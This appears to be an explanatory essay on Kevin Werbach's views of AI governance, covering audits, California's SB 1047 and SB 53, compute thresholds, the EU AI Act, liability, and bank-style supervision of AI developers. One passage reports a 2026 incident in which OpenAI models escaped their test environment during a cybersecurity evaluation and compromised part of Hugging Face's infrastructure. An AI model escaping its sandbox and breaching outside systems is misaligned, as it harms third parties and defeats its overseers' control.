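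Ravit Dotan, an AI ethics consultant who appeared in November 2025, thinks companies often know what they should do but are badly organised to do it. In her view, they put AI ethics in separate teams with little power, and their incentives discourage engineers from raising concerns. In his guide, Werbach partly addresses this by advising companies to give the accountable person or team real authority, but he doesn't explain how a manager who lacks it could get it.

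Accountability also becomes harder to assign as companies use more AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’*, described a report on this by Accenture and Wharton researchers other than Werbach. According to the report, companies can add agents quickly, but people still have to answer for the results. One manager responsible for hundreds of agents may have no realistic way to check their work.

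Audits could help because they bring in an outsider. Walter Haydock, whose company StackAware helps firms manage AI risk, told Werbach in April 2026 that he favours ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An independent body has to certify that a company meets ISO 42001, whereas a company can simply declare that it follows a voluntary framework. Haydock also said that about 90% of AI audit work is still manual, which limits how often companies can afford audits.

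How much an audit achieves depends on what the auditor examines. Rite Aid's policies required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but an auditor who checked a few hundred alerts would have found that employees were ignoring the rule. ISO 42001 is a standard for management systems, so a certificate alone is not evidence that a particular model is accurate.

### The missing data

Werbach acknowledges how little anyone knows about which governance mechanisms work. He told Knowledge at Wharton that even the companies furthest ahead, including some big technology firms, ask for data on this. Yet the guide he published later that year reads much like the list of best practices his lab had declined to offer, and it cites no studies of whether those practices work.

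Part of the trouble is that success is hard to see. Trey Causey, who used to lead responsible AI at the job site Indeed, said on the podcast in autumn 2025 that when a responsible AI team succeeds, nothing bad happens and few people notice, while its failures are highly visible. Counting incidents doesn't solve the problem, because a company that tests its systems carefully will find more faults than one that doesn't.

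Case studies have a similar weakness, since a collection of failures doesn't show how many others good governance prevented. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, for example, has written about Amazon's website outages in March 2026, one of which lasted six hours, as a lesson in governing AI agents. It called Amazon one of the world's most advanced adopters of generative AI, but a company can be advanced at using AI without governing it well.

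Insurers may eventually produce better evidence, since they lose money if they misjudge which precautions work. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, writes that some large insurers have begun to exclude these risks from their policies while start-ups compete to price them. Haydock hopes insurers will one day be able to use audit data to set their terms, but he thinks this is far off.

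Companies can take cheap precautions before there is proof that they work. The case for testing and for recording outcomes is stronger than the case for a governance board, because test results and records can reveal a fault directly, while a board may never hear about it. Testing and records would also help show whether the precautions work. A company that introduces an AI system in stages could require extra checks at some branches and compare their rates of errors and complaints with those at the rest. Rite Aid could have tried this in hundreds of stores, but its employees would first have had to record what happened after each alert.

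## What does he think governments should regulate?

Werbach thinks AI needs two kinds of regulation, which he called AI safety and AI governance in *SB 1047*, a newsletter post about a California bill (Werbach, 2024). Safety rules are meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful models. Governance rules require everyone who develops or deploys AI to take appropriate steps to map, measure and manage its risks. He has been more specific about safety rules, and he supported them before the alarming incidents of 2026.

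Werbach's example is a drugstore that buys facial recognition software to limit shoplifting, much as Rite Aid did. The store doesn't need to worry that its software will help someone build a bioweapon, but it should take reasonable steps against discriminatory bias "or suffer consequences." Those steps wouldn't stop a frontier model from causing mass harm, so he wants rules for both risks. Both sets of rules can apply to the same company, because a developer's most powerful model may also be used to screen job applicants.

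Werbach rejects the common argument that technology moves too fast for law. In *AI Policy 2.0*, Werbach (2024) points out that courts can apply old laws to new circumstances, as they do with the First Amendment and social media. Where new laws are necessary, he thinks they don't have to change as fast as the technology.

### The case for SB 1047

Werbach called SB 1047 the world's first major AI safety legislation. It applied to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Werbach said no model in use at the time was that large. He also described the bill as covering models that could cause $500 million of harm. In the bill itself, that figure was part of the definition of the "critical harm" that developers had to guard against, which also included mass casualties.

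Developers would have had to adopt safety standards, write a safety and security protocol and undergo audits. The state's attorney general could have taken action against those that did not comply.

Critics at first persuaded Werbach that these duties were unnecessary, "chillingly vague" and a threat to American AI development. He changed his mind after reading the bill, weighing the arguments and following the amendments by its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener. The table lists the main changes as Werbach described them.

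| Objection | Amendment |
|---|---|
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety could demand too much | Developers owe "reasonable care" |
| As computing gets cheaper, the bill would cover small developers | Only models that cost over $100 million to train count |
| Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that other people hold | The shutdown duty covers only copies under the developer's control |
| People who adapt an open model would inherit its developer's duties | Only those who spend $10 million on further training take on duties |
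| A new state AI agency might try to expand its own power | No new agency |
| Developers could face perjury charges over safety filings | No such charges |
| The state could punish an inadequate plan before any harm occurred | No such penalties |

Reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, means taking the precautions that a sensible actor in the same position would take. Critics had said that nobody can be certain a model will never enable critical harm. Werbach agreed, but replied that the bill didn't require certainty. He thought the earlier wording, "reasonable assurance", had meant much the same as "reasonable care", and that the change mainly stopped courts from reading the requirement too strictly.

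However, there are so few frontier developers that their own habits could define what counts as reasonable. Courts don't have to accept those habits. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry can be careless. But it is easier for a judge to see that a tugboat needs a radio than to determine which safety tests a new AI model needs.

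Werbach supported the bill although his intuition was that fears of catastrophe would prove overblown. He thought reasonable precautions made sense given the uncertainty and the size of the possible harm. This argument is sound if the burden of the precautions is small compared with the risk. Wiener said the bill only required what the leading labs were already doing. If so, it would add little burden, but it would also mostly just make existing promises enforceable. Werbach asked critics to show which provisions would chill innovation, and he thought the amendments had addressed many of their original objections.

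The last amendment in the table also weakened the bill. If the state can't penalise a bad safety plan until something goes wrong, the penalty may come too late to prevent the kind of harm the bill was about.

### Does safety belong to models or to systems?

Werbach considered an objection to SB 1047 from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor among the most compelling. They argue that safety is a property of deployed systems, while the bill targeted the models inside them. Their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* uses phishing as an example. A model can't detect whether a persuasive email it writes will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, because the harmful part may be a link that the sender adds later. An email filter has a better chance of catching that link.

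Werbach accepted that work on models has limits but thought developers should still make an effort. Safeguards can help in some situations even if skilled users can remove them, and everyone else can learn good practice from the leading labs' safety research. He also thought overseeing countless AI systems around the world was no substitute for regulating a few wealthy developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about misuse that depends on context, such as fraud, which no test of a model could rule out. Their objection is weaker when the danger comes from what the model can do. If a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its developer could test for that once, while thousands of deployers would be badly placed to do so. SB 1047 also regulated developers' conduct, including how they planned and secured their work, and didn't require them to prove that a model was safe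 in every setting.

A 2026 incident supports Werbach's case for regulating developers. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rules for deployers would not have applied to an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the fault was in the test environment, which is part of the system around the model, but OpenAI was responsible for both the model and the environment.

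### The veto, SB 53 and the computing threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its requirements didn't depend on whether a company was using AI in a high-risk setting.

A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that Wiener also wrote. It requires frontier developers to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Unlike SB 1047, the law imposes no general duty of reasonable care and doesn't require outside audits. In terms of Werbach's definition of accountability, it makes developers easier to evaluate but adds fewer obligations than SB 1047 would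 have.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a fixed threshold can let dangerous models through. SB 1047 would not have covered a model trained below the threshold, however capable it was. SB 53's duties for individual frontier models would not apply to such a model either, although a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still has duties as a company.

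The critics in 2024 had the opposite worry, that cheaper computing would bring small developers under the bill. The $100 million cost test dealt with that. But a model had to meet both the computing and cost tests to be covered, so the cost test could only reduce the number of models covered. It couldn't bring in powerful models that developers had learned to build with less computing.

SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, so officials could have corrected a badly chosen figure. A computing threshold is also practical because a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. The threshold could work as a first filter, but a law that relies on it alone may miss some of the models it was meant to cover.

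In early 2025, a cheap model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek shook the stock market. Werbach told The Philadelphia Citizen soon afterward that DeepSeek had led people to question whether the companies with the most computing power would always be ahead. But he thought the episode had more to do with the uncertain effects of open-source AI than with a fundamental change in costs.

### Europe's detailed rules

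In his SB 1047 post, Werbach said he was "frankly more worried" about the European Union's AI Act than about the California bill. The Act places detailed requirements on developers and deployers of many "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants.

Werbach supports governance rules in principle but worries about how detailed they are. He doesn't say how much detail would be right. A flexible standard may suit a frontier developer with a large legal team, while a drugstore chain might prefer a list of specific requirements so that it knows when it has done enough. Werbach himself once found SB 1047 too vague, even though it applied only to companies that could afford plenty of legal advice.

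An amendment has since postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk AI, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The requirements for uses such as hiring and credit will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028. The delay suggests that the requirements were hard to put into practice on time, but not that they were wrong.

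In July 2024, Werbach wrote in *AI Policy 2.0* that there would have to be an "AI Act 2.0", because lawmakers had added rules for general-purpose models late and left hard questions open. He also wrote that Apple and Meta were calling Europe's bluff by withholding some AI features there. The EU did later amend the Act, but it postponed rules for high-risk uses rather than those for the general-purpose models he had written about.

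In early 2025 he predicted that US disagreement would not stop the EU from implementing its AI Act. He was broadly right, since the Act is still in force, though he didn't mention the possibility of a long delay.

### The states and Congress

Werbach predicted that state laws would push the US federal government to act. By mid-2024, state legislators had proposed hundreds of AI bills, and Colorado had passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. Werbach wrote that if Republicans won that year's election, Congress would have a major debate about overriding state laws, especially if California's SB 1047 passed. In early 2025 he told The Philadelphia Citizen that even a government opposed to regulation would have to act if it didn't want to "cede control of this issue to the states".

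The pressure came quickly, even though SB 1047 had failed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for federal legislation to override them.

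States kept legislating. California, for example, passed a law to protect children who use chatbots, which Werbach discussed in Knowledge at Wharton's *How California's New AI Law Seeks to Safeguard Children*. In late November 2026, *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) still urged states to protect their citizens unless Congress acted. Werbach was right about the pressure for a federal override, but he had not claimed that it would succeed, and it met strong resistance in the Senate vote.

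### What liability can add

Werbach thinks rules set in advance need support from liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, even if no regulator has thought of the risk. Liability could cover gaps in laws like SB 1047 and the AI Act.

Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, puts more emphasis than Werbach on tort liability, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. On Werbach's podcast, he called it an inevitable and underappreciated force in AI governance. He expects it to challenge companies more as AI systems move from giving information to taking actions for their users.

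Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which draws on the history of cybersecurity. Cyber insurance has a disappointing record of improving security, which casts doubt on the hope, common among supporters of liability, that insurers will make companies safer by charging careless ones more. AI insurers would face similar problems because they have little data on which precautions work and the technology keeps changing.

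Catastrophes are an even harder case for liability. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent harm that would cost far more. Victims may also be unable to prove which model or company caused their losses. Werbach wants liability to complement regulation, so these problems don't refute him, but they suggest that liability will help more with biased hiring tools than with the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. They also make it more worrying that the amended bill dropped penalties for developers that plan badly but haven't yet caused harm.

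### What bank supervision can and cannot teach

Werbach has also looked to finance for a more flexible kind of oversight. He and Peter Conti-Brown, a Wharton professor of financial regulation, wrote a series on AI risk management that ran in Werbach's newsletter in March 2025. Some of it may have been written earlier, because the third part describes AI law "circa November 2024".

The two authors wrote the introduction, a history of AI risk management and the survey of AI law. They asked what AI regulators could learn from banking and securities regulation and promised "lessons (and anti-lessons)", so they didn't assume the banking model should simply carry over.

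Other contributions came from guests. *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Conti-Brown and Werbach as co-authors, but the argument is their colleague Cary Coglianese's. He thinks the basic difficulty in regulating AI is that the tools, their uses and the harms they cause vary so much. Jeremy Kress, of the University of Michigan, wrote about the design of US financial regulation, and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly wrote about risks that he thinks people working on AI safety ignore.

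Bank supervision differs from ordinary regulation because it relies on continuing judgment. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe it as the use of discretion within broad, deliberately vague rules. Banks manage their own risks day to day, while supervisors represent a government that has in effect guaranteed the financial system and must deal with the remaining risk.

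This approach could avoid some of the problems with SB 1047 and the AI Act. A supervisor responsible for a whole company could examine a dangerous model whether or not it took 10^26 operations to train, and could change its questions as the technology changed. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a separate paper, argues for supervision and observes that supervisors often use their wide powers effectively, even though oversight of them is sometimes limited.

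But some of what makes bank supervision work is missing for AI. Governments insure bank deposits and lend to banks in a crisis, which gives them a direct financial stake and considerable leverage over banks. They have no such arrangement with AI developers, even though the public would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. Bank examiners also have established measures, such as how much capital a bank holds against losses, but nobody has an equally well-tested measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

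Even with these advantages, bank supervisors can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough.

Secrecy is a particular problem for someone who cares about accountability. Conti-Brown and Vanatta note that US bank supervisors have used their judgment mostly in secret for over 160 years. A supervisor of AI companies that worked mostly in secret might hold developers to account, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was doing its job well. Publishing at least some findings would help, although details of security weaknesses might have to stay private.

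Werbach and Conti-Brown have continued to work together, publishing a commentary in The Wall Street Journal on May 18, 2026, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Werbach's CV (2026) also lists a work in progress with Conti-Brown, *Supervising Risk: A New Deal for Artificial Intelligence*. The title suggests they now have their own proposal. Conti-Brown argued for the idea by himself in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026), explaining how supervision and stress tests could help manage the risks of AI companies. A stress test checks whether a bank could survive a specified crisis.

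### Has he changed his mind about catastrophe?

Werbach gave Knowledge at Wharton two interviews in 2026 that put more weight on government action. The August interview, *Can AI Companies Regulate Themselves?*, covers why companies "can't be left to regulate themselves" and how governments should respond to increasingly powerful systems, according to its summary. The October interview, on AI's growing risks, covers why regulation of frontier models "may be necessary".

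Werbach's rejection of self-regulation leaves open who should regulate AI. In August 2026, Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed in *Lawfare Daily* a proposed AI regulator, reportedly under White House review, that would resemble FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that oversees US brokers. FINRA answers to a government agency, so a similar body for AI would not amount to companies regulating themselves. Its independence would depend on who controlled its budget and rules.

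In 2024, Werbach's intuition was that fears of catastrophe were overblown, but he already supported binding rules for frontier developers. He seems more worried in the interviews, though neither summary includes a prediction of catastrophe. His policy view has changed less than his tone, and "may be necessary" is, if anything, more cautious than his endorsement of SB 1047.
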